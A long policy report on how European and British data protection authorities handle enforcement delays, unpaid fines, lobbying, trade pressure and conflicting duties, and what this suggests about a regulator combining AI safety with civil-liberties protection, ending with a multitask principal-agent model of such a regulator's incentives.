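The main argument for the slower route is that it produces better decisions, which matters for a large fine, because the company has time to answer and other authorities check the reasoning. But the WhatsApp decision went through all those checks and is still in court, so a regulator that waits for a decision nobody will challenge may never act. Emergency orders also carry a risk, because thirty authorities could issue conflicting ones, some of them only to be seen to act.

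A national order also covers too small an area when the harm can cross borders. Italy's order protected people in Italy because it dealt with the misuse of their own data. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, blocking it in Italy would not protect Italians from a user in Austria. The order would have to apply across the EU at once and reach the developer, and even then it could not stop someone outside the EU from using the model. A central body is better placed to give such an order, which is one argument for the EU's choice to have the AI Office supervise general-purpose models.

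A mistaken central order would also do more damage. Italians could manage without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, but hospitals and companies across Europe now depend on such models. Italy's 30-day ratification rule is a useful precedent for an interim order that lapses unless a court confirms it, although in Italy the authority's own board confirmed the order.

Violations of civil liberties can spread in days too. Around the start of 2026, X users used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an ordinary inquiry on 17 February, weeks after the images spread. If that inquiry takes as long as the one into Tinder, the decision will come in December 2032.

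## How data protection authorities handle conflicting duties

An authority can also delay or drop a case because punishing the company would conflict with another of its duties. Data protection authorities advise companies that they may later have to fine, and Britain's authority must also consider economic growth. The authorities have largely handled these two conflicts themselves, with mixed results. They also supervise police forces that need personal data to solve crimes. This conflict between security and privacy is the closest to the one a combined regulator would face. In the best-known European case, the authority argued for privacy, but legislators made the decision.

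### The EDPS's order to Europol

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses data from national police forces, including data copied from seized phones and computers. A drug dealer's phone also holds messages from his dentist and his children's school. Under its 2016 law, Europol could keep data only on certain groups of people, such as suspects, their associates, victims and witnesses, so it had to sort each collection first. Some collections were so large that Europol had not sorted them, according to Riehle's *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* (2022).

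The EDPS opened an inquiry into these collections in April 2019, according to its published answers to questions about the case. It admonished Europol in September 2020, and Europol made some changes. The EDPS thought them inadequate, and on 3 January 2022 it ordered Europol to delete data on people with no established link to crime (European Data Protection Supervisor's *EDPS orders Europol to erase data concerning individuals with no established link* (2022)). The order gave Europol six months to sort each new collection and a year to deal with those it already held. PrivacyWeb's *Uitspraak* repeats an estimate by The Guardian that Europol held at least four petabytes of data.

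Europol replied that the order would affect its "ability to analyse complex and large datasets" for national police forces. Ylva Johansson, then the European commissioner for home affairs, said the potential risk "is huge" (IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022)). Their concern was reasonable, because a phone number that means nothing to investigators today may matter a great deal after the next arrest, and they cannot check it against deleted data. But the same reasoning would justify keeping everybody's data for ever, since anyone might become relevant to an investigation. The people concerned had usually done nothing wrong and had no idea that Europol held their messages.

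Legislators were already revising Europol's law, and they settled the dispute in Europol's favour. The amended law took effect on 28 June 2022, less than six months after the EDPS's order and before the order's one-year deadline expired. It gives Europol 18 months to sort a new collection, or up to three years in justified cases, and lets it keep unsorted data for longer to support a specific investigation. Two transitional provisions let Europol keep using older collections for an investigation if the country that supplied them asked. Member states saw keeping the data as crucial for fighting crime, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*.

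In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the two transitional provisions. It argued that they infringed its independence by retroactively legalising Europol's past conduct and in effect cancelling the EDPS's order (eucrim's *General Court*). A year later the court refused to hear the case because the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS's legal position, so it never considered whether they were lawful (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor*, 2023). *Case T-578/22*, a research note from Utrecht University, concluded that the EDPS would have to make "the best of it" with its limited administrative powers.

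The EDPS appealed. In May 2025 the Advocate General advised the Court of Justice that the EDPS had the right to sue (Campos Sánchez-Bordona (2025), in *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona*). The court had still not ruled when the EDPS completed its 2025 annual report in February 2026, so more than four years after the order, no court had decided whether legislators were entitled to undo it.

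The EDPS lost on the main question, but it applies the law it objects to and still influences how Europol builds its systems. In 2025 it confirmed to Europol that the 2022 rules cover data the agency has not fully sorted. It also issued eight opinions on new or changed Europol systems, several of which involved machine learning. Europol paused one consultation, on a tool that finds faces in images and blurs those of children, because it was unclear which rules governed training the tool on publicly available data.

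Legislators had a good claim to decide how long the police may keep data, because that is a political choice and voters can remove the people who make it. Doing so retroactively, in response to an order against the agency they were helping, is harder to defend. The GDPR and similar laws protect an authority from instructions and dismissal, but not from a new law that legalizes conduct it has just condemned. A combined regulator that ordered the police to stop using a face recognition system could be overruled in the same way.

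### National security

Data protection authorities have even less influence over intelligence agencies. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security is "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the GDPR does not apply to activities outside EU law. A country may give its authority some power over its intelligence agencies, but EU law does not require it to. Data protection authorities do oversee the police, though mostly under a separate 2016 directive that gives the police more freedom than the GDPR gives companies.

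Whether EU data protection law applies to national security surveillance depends largely on who handles the data. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice considered a British law that let the government order telecoms companies to pass customers' data to intelligence agencies. The court held that EU law applied, despite the national security purpose, because the companies were handing over the data. EU data protection law generally does not cover data that an agency collects with its own equipment.

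British data protection law covers the intelligence agencies, but a minister can certify that an exemption is necessary for national security. The certificate is conclusive proof unless someone directly affected persuades a tribunal to quash it. So even where the data protection authority has formal powers, the government usually decides when security comes first.

A combined regulator could not avoid national security, because intelligence agencies would hold much of the evidence about who is trying to misuse AI, and they use advanced models themselves. Most data protection authorities have little experience of weighing secret evidence of a threat against people's rights, because such cases fall outside their legal remit.

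### Advising companies and punishing them

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) regularly faces the conflict between advising companies and enforcing the law against them. From 2021 to 2025, it discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek (Data Protection Commission, 25 September 2026). Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan said in May that AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies, and that 79% of that AI contact concerns generative AI (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). Generative AI therefore accounts for about a fifth of the DPC's contact with companies.

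The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which a company shows the DPC's supervision staff its plans and risk assessments before launch, and the staff say what they think the company should change. Most of these discussions ended in recommendations. The DPC says it obtained significant improvements in how companies justify using personal data, how much they use, what they tell people and how they protect children.

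Such improvements followed the DPC's interventions in two earlier cases. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the DPC said it had not received enough information. Google launched it a month later with clearer explanations and more controls for users, and agreed to report back after three months. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts at the DPC's request. Before starting the training in May 2025, Meta gave users more notice and a simpler objection form, and added steps to remove identifying details.

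The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) latest intervention concerned AI agents that can read a user's email and direct messages. Several companies had planned to train their models on what these agents read, according to *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. If someone wrote to a friend about an illness and the friend had connected an agent, the message could have been used for training without either of them having thought about it. The DPC told the companies that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it.

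This is a better result than a fine seven years later, because the DPC obtained it after weeks of discussion and before the companies had used the messages in a way that would be very hard to undo. But the DPC did not name the companies, so users cannot check whether their own email provider had such a plan or has kept its promise. It also published no decision that a court could review or that would bind companies that took no part. The DPC is still discussing health data and other specially protected information, and only some of the companies have made promises about it so far.

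Critics of this approach fear that a regulator will not punish what it has advised on. If a product turns out to be unlawful, the DPC may have to admit that its own staff saw the plans and missed the problem. The company will say that it followed their advice. Supervision staff also rely on companies to show them unfinished products voluntarily, and companies might stop doing so after a large fine.

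The privacy group noyb thinks this happened with Facebook's advertising. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook stopped relying on consent for personalised ads and treated them as part of its contract with each user. noyb said the company had discussed the change with the DPC in ten confidential meetings. In a draft decision in 2021, the DPC accepted the contract argument in principle and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for not explaining the arrangement clearly. The EDPB rejected the argument, and in January 2023 the DPC fined Meta €210 million over Facebook.

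The meetings do not prove that the DPC approved the change, and it may have read the law differently from its counterparts. But outsiders could not tell whether it was defending its view of the law or its earlier advice. The one-stop-shop helped because authorities that had not attended the meetings could object, a check that a single national AI regulator would lack.

There is also evidence against the critics, since advising a company has not stopped the DPC from acting against it. The DPC took X to court over Grok after months of talks with the company, and it opened an inquiry into the Google model behind Bard even though it had reviewed the chatbot before launch. A harder test would be a company that followed all the DPC's recommendations and still broke the law, because the DPC would then have to find fault with its own advice.

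A combined regulator would need early access to unreleased models even more than the DPC does, so it could hardly stop advising. It could reduce the conflict by using different staff for advice and investigations and by publishing its main recommendations when a product launches. The EDPS has similarly chosen to keep its new AI duties apart from its data protection work, which its annual report calls a strict "functional separation". Separate staff help less when the same leaders approve both the advice and the fine, as the DPC's three commissioners do.

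### Growth and enforcement in Britain

Since 2017, Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has had a legal duty that weighs against enforcement. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires it, like many other regulators, to consider "the desirability of promoting economic growth", which includes acting only when needed and proportionately.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further. The ICO's principal objective is now to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in its use. In pursuing it, the ICO must consider whichever of these are relevant:

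- promoting innovation
- promoting competition
- preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime
- safeguarding public and national security
- the fact that children may be less aware of the risks

A duty to consider something is weaker than a duty to achieve it. The ICO can still fine an innovative company, provided it can show a court that it took innovation into account. The law does not specify how much weight each consideration should get, so the ICO has considerable discretion, and outsiders can rarely tell how it used that discretion in a particular case.

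In November 2025 more than 70 organisations, lawyers and academics, including Open Rights Group, asked a parliamentary committee to investigate what they called a collapse in enforcement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They were particularly angry that the ICO had not opened a formal investigation into a 2022 data leak at the Ministry of Defence. An official there had leaked a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom feared the Taliban.

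The ICO answered that it has a range of powers and chooses among them. It had said it was reassured by the steps the ministry had taken after the leak. Since 2022 it has also generally preferred to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them, because a fine comes out of the budget for public services and may hurt the same people as the breach did. As for companies, it said in October 2026 that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data, without being fined (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It also warned the makers of AI agents that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

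The growth duty is probably not the main reason for the decline the campaigners describe. It was already in force in 2020, when the ICO fined British Airways £20 million and the hotel chain Marriott £18.4 million. In October 2025, after the new Act had passed, the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a breach that affected 6.6 million people. The campaigners' strongest example concerns a ministry and had nothing to do with economic growth, so the ICO's policy towards public bodies explains it better.

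That policy should worry anyone who wants a combined regulator to protect civil liberties, because such a regulator must restrain the state as well as companies. The ICO is right that fining a hospital may hurt patients. But a reprimand is a light penalty for a ministry, and the Afghans on the list had no other regulator to turn to.

The growth duty could still have a gradual effect that the largest fines do not show. Officials who must justify each case in terms of innovation may drop doubtful ones early, and nobody counts investigations that never began. The changes made by the ten developers are also hard to assess, because the count does not distinguish a company that rewrote a privacy notice from one that stopped using people's data.

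### Do privacy authorities undervalue everything else?

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that privacy authorities care only about privacy. The GDPR's preamble says that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights. But an authority gets the blame when personal data leaks, and rarely when a crime goes unsolved or a useful product never appears. This probably affects its judgment.

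Norway's COVID-19 app tested how a data protection authority weighs privacy against a danger to life. The app recorded people's locations and contacts and stored them centrally, so that health officials could warn anyone who had been near an infected person. In June 2020 the data protection authority announced that it intended to ban the app. It thought the intrusion was no longer justified, because few people were infected and too few were using the app for it to work well. The public health institute disagreed, but stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. Its director warned that this would leave the country less prepared if infections rose again.

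Infections did rise that autumn, and a replacement app arrived only in December. It protected privacy much better, because phones exchanged random codes and no central database recorded where people had been. Nobody knows how many infections the first app would have prevented, but it had so few users that the number may have been very small. The authority's decision was defensible and led to a better design, but it also meant about six months without an app.

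The authority asked whether the threat was serious enough at that moment to justify the intrusion. That works for an epidemic, where officials can watch case numbers rise and change their minds. The same reasoning would be dangerous if a combined regulator applied it to catastrophic risk, because a regulator that waited for visible harm before allowing any monitoring for biological weapons would probably act too late.

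The Irish DPC has been similarly firm about AI that detects fraud. Some companies did not want to tell people about such systems in advance because fraudsters might then evade them. The DPC acknowledged this risk but insisted that companies must inform people before using their data (Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Transparency came up in 72% of its supervision decisions.

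Much of what looks like the bias the critics describe comes from the law. The GDPR requires companies to inform people, and any exception for crime has to come mainly from legislators. The Data Protection Commission would exceed its powers if it waived the rule whenever it thought a fraud detector was useful. Its annual report also says that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist", which suggests that it doesn't care only about data protection. The better criticism is that legislators gave these authorities one right to protect and left everything else to other bodies.

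### Arguing for one side and deciding between both

That division of labour is the main reason the authorities' record is little guide to how a combined regulator would handle security. The EDPS could argue wholeheartedly for privacy because Europol, the Commission and national governments were arguing for security, and legislators then chose. The head of a combined regulator would hear both arguments from their own staff and have to choose between them. If the regulator let the police keep the data, it would share responsibility for the intrusion, and if it ordered deletion, people would blame it for the next attack.

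The authorities do some weighing of security needs against privacy. The EDPS gave Europol a year to sort its old collections when it could have demanded immediate deletion, and its opinions on Europol's new systems consider whether each one is necessary and proportionate. The Norwegian authority considered infection rates. But they were deciding how far an intrusion could go, while another body remained responsible for catching criminals or controlling the epidemic. Their record shows that a data protection authority can competently limit a security measure, but not that it would order an intrusive one when the evidence justified it.

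Britain may soon provide better evidence, because the 2025 Act requires the ICO itself to consider crime and national security. Useful cases would be those in which the ICO allows something on security grounds that it would otherwise have forbidden, and publishes its reasons. Even these would be an imperfect guide, because data protection remains the ICO's principal objective and nobody will hold it responsible for failing to prevent an attack.

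A combined regulator could also make the conflict harder to see. The EDPS lost its dispute with Europol, but the public could follow it through a published order, a vote on a new law and a lawsuit. If both sides had worked for the same regulator, its head could have settled the matter privately, and the people whose data Europol held might never have learned of the objection.

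## How companies and governments push back

Europol escaped the EDPS's order because legislators changed the law. Technology companies have lobbied for new laws too, but they have also sued, gained support from Washington and kept products out of Europe. Lawsuits have had the most measurable effect, leaving uncollected more than 99% of the fines that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has imposed.

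### Why Ireland has collected so little

By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Most of the money received came from one €17 million fine on Meta. That was the only one of nine fines above €5 million that the state had collected by June 2024, according to the Fiscal Council's *Potential windfalls from data protection fines* (2024). Little has come in for recent years, according to figures obtained under freedom of information law and reported in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

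| Year of the fine | Fines imposed | Paid by January 2026 | Share paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | €530 million | €125,000 | 0.02% |

The law firm Arthur Cox describes a case in which the DPC fined a Dublin education board over a breach affecting about 13,000 student grant applicants. That fine exactly matches the amount paid for 2025, so the only offender to have paid by then seems to have been a public body.

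Irish law explains much of the gap. According to *Decisions*, from the Data Protection Commission (DPC), a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and the DPC cannot collect it during an appeal. In February 2026, DPC chair Des Hogan told a parliamentary committee that large platforms were challenging all but two of the fines it had imposed on them. The Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases* reports that he asked whether the state wanted to pay for legal teams similar to the platforms'.

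An appeal can be profitable even if the company loses. Meta has kept the €1.2 billion that the DPC fined it in May 2023. At 3% a year, that sum would have earned about €130 million by now, which is more than four times the DPC's annual state funding and probably far more than Meta's legal costs. The European Commission avoids this problem in competition cases, where a company that appeals must pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Ireland could adopt the same rule without weakening the right to appeal.

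One lawsuit can also delay others. In 2024 the Irish High Court paused Meta's challenge to a €265 million fine until the EU's top court had ruled on WhatsApp, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta challenge against €265m fine in data privacy case adjourned*. The Court of Appeal later overturned the pause because challenges to public bodies should move quickly, as McCann FitzGerald's *Meta Platforms Ireland v Data Protection Commission* explains. But Meta's appeal against the €1.2 billion fine was on hold until the EU court ruled in February 2026, according to MLex's *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*.

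### What orders achieved while appeals ran

Suspending an order leaves people exposed to the conduct the authority condemned, whereas an unpaid fine mainly hurts the state's finances. Irish law treats orders more strictly than fines, in that an appeal does not automatically suspend an order. The company must ask a court for a stay, as the High Court judge explained in TikTok's case (Mulcahy (2025), in *[2025] IEHC 619*).

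In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and gave it six months to stop letting staff in China access Europeans' data. TikTok denied breaking the law and told the court that complying would cost it more than €1 billion and force thousands of employees to relocate. The DPC replied that the transfers put the fundamental rights of 159 million monthly users at risk. In November the court suspended the order. It thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be nearly impossible to quantify, according to RTÉ's *TikTok EU-China data transfers should be allowed during appeal, Supreme Court confirms*.

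The Supreme Court kept the suspension in place in April 2026 but made future ones harder to get. To suspend an order that protects many people, a company must now normally show a strong case that is likely to succeed. An arguable case used to be enough. Matheson's *Raising the bar* sets out the court's seven-part test. Heavy losses alone will not justify a suspension, because the court regards the expense of complying, even with an order that turns out to be unlawful, as "a cost of conducting business in certain sectors of the economy" (quoted in Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated*).

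In June 2026 the High Court agreed with the DPC that TikTok had broken the law, but cancelled the orders and told the DPC to reconsider them. The DPC had refused to look at an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer security measures made no difference, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). If the DPC wants new sanctions, it must restart the process and TikTok can appeal again, according to Halpin's *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*. The size of the fine was still undecided in July, according to Newman's *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (2026).

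Almost five years after the inquiry began, no order to stop the transfers had taken effect. TikTok's lawyers were partly responsible, but the DPC had also made errors that a court could not ignore. And because it had allowed six months for compliance, the DPC would struggle to argue that a further delay was dangerous.

Meta avoided a similar order with help from diplomacy. In May 2023 the DPC told it to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States. Meta told the High Court that it stood to lose about $714 million in revenue and might have to delete users' data irreversibly, and the court suspended the order, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook owner granted stay on order that it suspend Europe-US data transfers* (2023). In July 2023 the Commission approved a new framework for such transfers, so Meta never had to stop them.

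An order about Meta's advertising was more effective. The DPC had told Meta to find a lawful basis for personalised ads, and Meta replaced its contract argument with another that did not require consent. After Norway temporarily banned the practice, the EDPB instructed the DPC in October 2023 to prohibit it across the European Economic Area, with the ban taking effect a week after the DPC served it on Meta. The EDPB's *86th Plenary meeting* notes that Meta had by then proposed to ask users for consent. However, Meta's appeals against the related fines were still running in June 2024.

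The short deadline probably helped, as did Meta's ability to comply by changing what it asked users, whereas TikTok said it would have to reorganise its workforce. But users won only a partial victory, because Meta made them choose between accepting personalised ads and paying for a subscription. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for that choice, under a different law.

Governments also fight orders in court. In 2025 the DPC fined Ireland's Department of Social Protection €550,000 and gave it nine months to stop processing facial scans of people who apply for a public services card. The department has appealed, so the state may be fighting its own regulator in one case while wanting it to win against Meta in another.

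### Lobbying and the definition of personal data

The digital industry spent a record €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up from €97 million four years earlier. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) takes these figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. Consumer prices rose by about a fifth over the period, so the real increase was a little under 30%. The 2025 total is about five times the DPC's state funding, though the lobbying covered every kind of digital law. The five largest American platforms also average more than one meeting a day with the Commission.

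In November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would narrow the definition of personal data, which would reduce the reach of every data protection authority. The package would suit many companies, although their money and meetings do not prove that they influenced it.

The GDPR covers information about anyone who can be identified by means that the company or somebody else is reasonably likely to use. The amendment would limit this test to the means that the company holding the information is reasonably likely to use. Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its patient records with codes, keeps the list that links the two, and sends the coded records to an AI developer. The records would still be personal data for the hospital. But if the developer had no realistic way to work out who the patients were, the GDPR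 would not apply to its copy, and a data protection authority could not use its GDPR powers to investigate how the developer used it.

The Commission argues that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive. A small firm that cannot tell whose data it holds poses less danger than one that can, and it may not be able to afford the same paperwork. The change would also give companies more reason to remove names. The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in September 2025, when it held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who receives them.

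This argument is weak because a company's inability to identify people can be temporary. The AI developer might buy a second set of records next year and match the two, and the authority would have had no reason to check on it in the meantime. Lokot and Culloty (2026), in *Opening Statement on the Digital Omnibus Package*, also doubt that small firms would gain much. They told an Irish parliamentary committee that the main beneficiaries appeared to be large, mostly American companies that had lobbied hard for deregulation. The Commission had not done a dedicated assessment of the effect on people's rights.

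Other amendments concern AI more directly. They would let developers train models on personal data without consent by relying on their "legitimate interest", and leave health data and other sensitive information in a training set if removing it was too difficult. The package would also restrict people's right to see the data a company holds about them, which might shorten the queue of complaints in Dublin by leaving people with fewer grounds to complain.

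In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS issued a joint opinion that supported simplification but raised significant concerns about the narrower scope of data protection. They also thought the package might create legal uncertainty, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. Greater certainty was one of the Commission's aims, but a company would have to work out what each recipient of its data could discover, and the answer might change whenever the recipient obtained new data or better software.

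Lobbying may have helped to put the amendment into a draft law, but the authorities have had some success against it so far. In October the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, so the amendment is unlikely to survive unless the European Parliament insists on it.

### Tariff threats and the delayed Google fine

In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their access to American chips. The most direct target was the Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law and its rules for the largest platforms. Zenner and Koomen say that tariff threats had already made it hesitate that year over decisions against Apple and Meta. It eventually fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

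A more serious case followed in early 2026. The Commission's competition department had prepared a fine against Google over its search engine, but Commission president Ursula von der Leyen personally ordered a delay, according to a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Zenner and Koomen cite. More than 30 civil society organisations called this a capitulation. The report does not prove that American pressure caused the delay, and the Commission had not always given way. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation.

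The Commission is vulnerable because it negotiates trade with the governments whose companies it polices. The EU exports roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States each year. One extra percentage point of tariff would add about €5 billion a year to their cost, more than all the fines the DPC has ever imposed. The Commission's president is responsible for both trade and enforcement, so she probably sometimes considers one when deciding the other.

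A national data protection authority has no tariffs to negotiate and may not take instructions. In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Google €403 million for its use of location data, and its three commissioners made that decision themselves (Data Protection Commission, 2026). One of them was Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist. The comparison is imperfect because the fine was fairly small for a company of Google's size, and Washington has complained more about the EU's platform rules than about the GDPR. Ireland's government also depends heavily on taxes from American companies, and it controls the DPC's budget and appointments. It can put pressure on the DPC slowly, but it cannot lawfully order the commissioners to stop a fine.

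AI supervision in the EU is more exposed to this kind of pressure than data protection is, because the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. Zenner and Koomen propose eventually moving the Office's enforcement work to a separate agency, partly to keep enforcement out of trade negotiations.

### Keeping products out of Europe

Companies can also put pressure on a regulator by warning that the public may lose a service it uses. In its annual report of February 2022, Meta warned that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it could not send data to the United States. In May 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) still ordered it to stop the transfers. Meta challenged the order in court and continued to operate in Europe.

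Apple temporarily withheld its new AI features, Apple Intelligence, from the EU. It announced the decision in June 2024, citing rules that require it to open its devices to competitors. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple was in effect admitting the features would restrict competition. In March 2025 the Commission gave Apple detailed instructions on opening the iPhone to other companies' products. Apple Intelligence arrived on European iPhones at about the same time.

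When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it did not license the versions that could interpret images to people and companies based in the EU. It had blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Three months earlier, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had persuaded Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' posts. The DPC did not drop its demands in order to get the model.

These companies may have been cautious rather than bluffing or bullying. A firm that does not know whether a product is lawful has good reason to wait, and regulators sometimes want it to, as when Google postponed its chatbot Bard because the DPC had too little information. The regulators in these cases did not publicly give way, perhaps because Europeans could manage without the products. Threatening to withhold a product may work better on legislators, who can present its absence as proof that the rules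 are too strict.

### The companies' case

Some of the legal uncertainty that companies complain about is real. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements for sending data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, that the Commission had approved. A company could therefore follow the official rules and learn years later that they were invalid. After Meta's €1.2 billion fine, Alexandre Roure of the industry association CCIA Europe urged governments to approve the replacement without delay, because the legal uncertainty would persist until they did (ITPro's *Meta to fight “unjustified” record $1.3 billion GDPR fine*).

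Authorities also disagree with one another. The DPC fined Meta under pressure from stricter authorities on the EDPB, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Meta Receives Record 1.2 Billion EUR Fine*. The DPC had also accepted Meta's contract argument about advertising before the EDPB rejected it. A company that relies on its lead authority's view of the law can still receive a large fine. The number of laws adds to the difficulty. Zenner and Koomen count 171 EU digital laws enforced by 315 bodies, and TikTok's video recommendation system must comply with at least four of those laws.

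Appeals have also exposed mistakes. A court in Rome annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI, and the High Court found that the DPC had ignored evidence from TikTok. Hogan himself expects to lose some cases. An authority that can fine a company 4% of its turnover and order it to rebuild its systems needs a court to check its work, especially since nobody else may give it instructions.

But the right to appeal does not require appeals to be free of risk. A company could pay into a guarantee and still argue that it owes nothing. Legal uncertainty is also a poor excuse once the law is clear. In 2023 the EDPB found it necessary to ban Meta's advertising practice, partly because the company had not shown compliance with orders from the previous winter.

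### If the order were to halt an AI model

A combined regulator would face more determined opposition, because its orders could cost a company far more than a fine. If an AI developer earned €50 billion a year, half of it from one model, halting that model would cost about €68 million a day, and the developer would go to court on the first day. After 29 days the loss would reach about €2 billion, the highest fine the GDPR would allow for a company of that size.

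The Irish Supreme Court's test suggests how such a case might go. The court thought a stay would have been justified if TikTok had a strong case, because the effect on the company was "immense" and the risks to users were not significant. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator would have a much stronger argument against a stay. But it would have to demonstrate the danger before anyone had been hurt, perhaps with test results too dangerous to publish. The requirement for a strong case would help the regulator, since the company must show it is likely to win.

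Temporary stays are a bigger problem. The High Court suspended the orders against TikTok in June 2025 and did not hear full arguments about a stay until October. This made no practical difference because the orders were not due to take effect until the end of October. But four months would be far too long to suspend an order halting a dangerous model. A law that creates halt orders should forbid any suspension until a judge has seen the regulator's evidence, and guarantee the company a hearing within days.

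Compensation could make stays rarer. Under the Irish test, a court should seldom suspend an order if the company could later recover its losses as damages. A government could promise to compensate developers for unlawful halts, which would remove their best argument for a stay. At €68 million a day, though, an unlawful halt of one month would cost taxpayers about €2 billion. That cost might make a regulator hesitate to halt a model even when it should.

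Foreign governments would have stronger reasons to intervene than they do over privacy. They regard leading AI companies as strategic assets, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the same models. If a country's hospitals and cyber defences relied on American models and chips, a threat to withhold them would be harder to ignore than the absence of Apple Intelligence was for Europeans. Withdrawing a model from a country would not solve the safety problem, because an attacker elsewhere could still use it to harm that country.

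Fear of catastrophe could also win the regulator allies. The US administration has held back models that it considered dangerous, so it might accept, or even welcome, a foreign regulator's order to halt such a model. It would have less sympathy for an order that stopped an American company from training on people's messages or selling face recognition to the police. The head of a combined regulator could therefore quietly drop a rights case to secure American cooperation on a dangerous model, and could sincerely believe that this saved lives. A separate rights regulator could also be pressed to drop the case, but doing so would not help its own work.

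## What happens to other agencies given two missions

A regulator may neglect one of its two jobs even when no company or government presses it to. If Parliament and the press notice one kind of result more than the other, staff have a reason to favour that kind, a problem economists have described in a simple model. Other public agencies offer a longer record than data protection authorities do. American agencies that combined regulation with other work have tended to do worse than the rest. But the best-known failures involved regulators that also promoted an industry or collected money from it, which differs from combining safety and civil liberties.

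### Why an agency may drop the job nobody can measure

If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers will probably spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity or clear speech. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use this example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to introduce a general model of people who divide limited attention among several tasks.

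A simplified version fits a combined regulator. Let e1 be its effort on complaints and e2 its effort on preventing catastrophes. The rewards for visible results, such as praise or a bigger budget, are b1 and b2 per unit of effort. The regulator chooses e1 and e2, neither below zero, to maximise:

b1·e1 + b2·e2 − c(e1 + e2)²/2

The last term is the cost of effort, which rises faster as total effort grows. If b1 = 3, b2 = 2 and c = 0.03, for example, an extra unit of work on either job adds 0.03 times the total effort so far to that cost. Work on complaints always earns more, so the regulator keeps adding effort there until it reaches 100 units, where one more would add 3 to the cost and earn 3. One more unit on prevention would add the same cost but earn only 2, so the regulator puts no effort into prevention.

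Prevention earns two thirds as much as complaints and still gets nothing. It would get nothing even if its reward rose to 2.99.

This extreme result depends on the two kinds of effort being interchangeable, so that only their total affects the cost. People are less interchangeable than money, since a lawyer who answers complaints usually can't test a model for dangerous abilities. The jobs may also help each other. An inspector who examines a model because of a discrimination complaint may learn something about how it could be misused. A cost of c(e1² + e2² + 2k·e1·e2)/2 allows for both possibilities, where k is the extent to which work on one job raises the cost of the other. Setting k to 1 gives the original formula.

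| k | How the jobs interact | Effort on complaints | Effort on prevention | Prevention's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Effort is fully interchangeable | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | Each job partly competes with the other | 89 | 22 | 20% |
| 0 | Neither job affects the other | 100 | 67 | 40% |
| −0.5 | Each job makes the other easier | 178 | 156 | 47% |

The agency puts some effort into prevention as soon as k falls below two thirds. The more that work on one job helps with the other, the less it matters that one of them is rewarded less.

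In a normal year, a real regulator would probably get more credit for handling complaints than for preventing catastrophes. It could report how many cases it had concluded, but nobody can count the catastrophes it prevented, because a year without one looks the same whether its inspectors worked well or did nothing.

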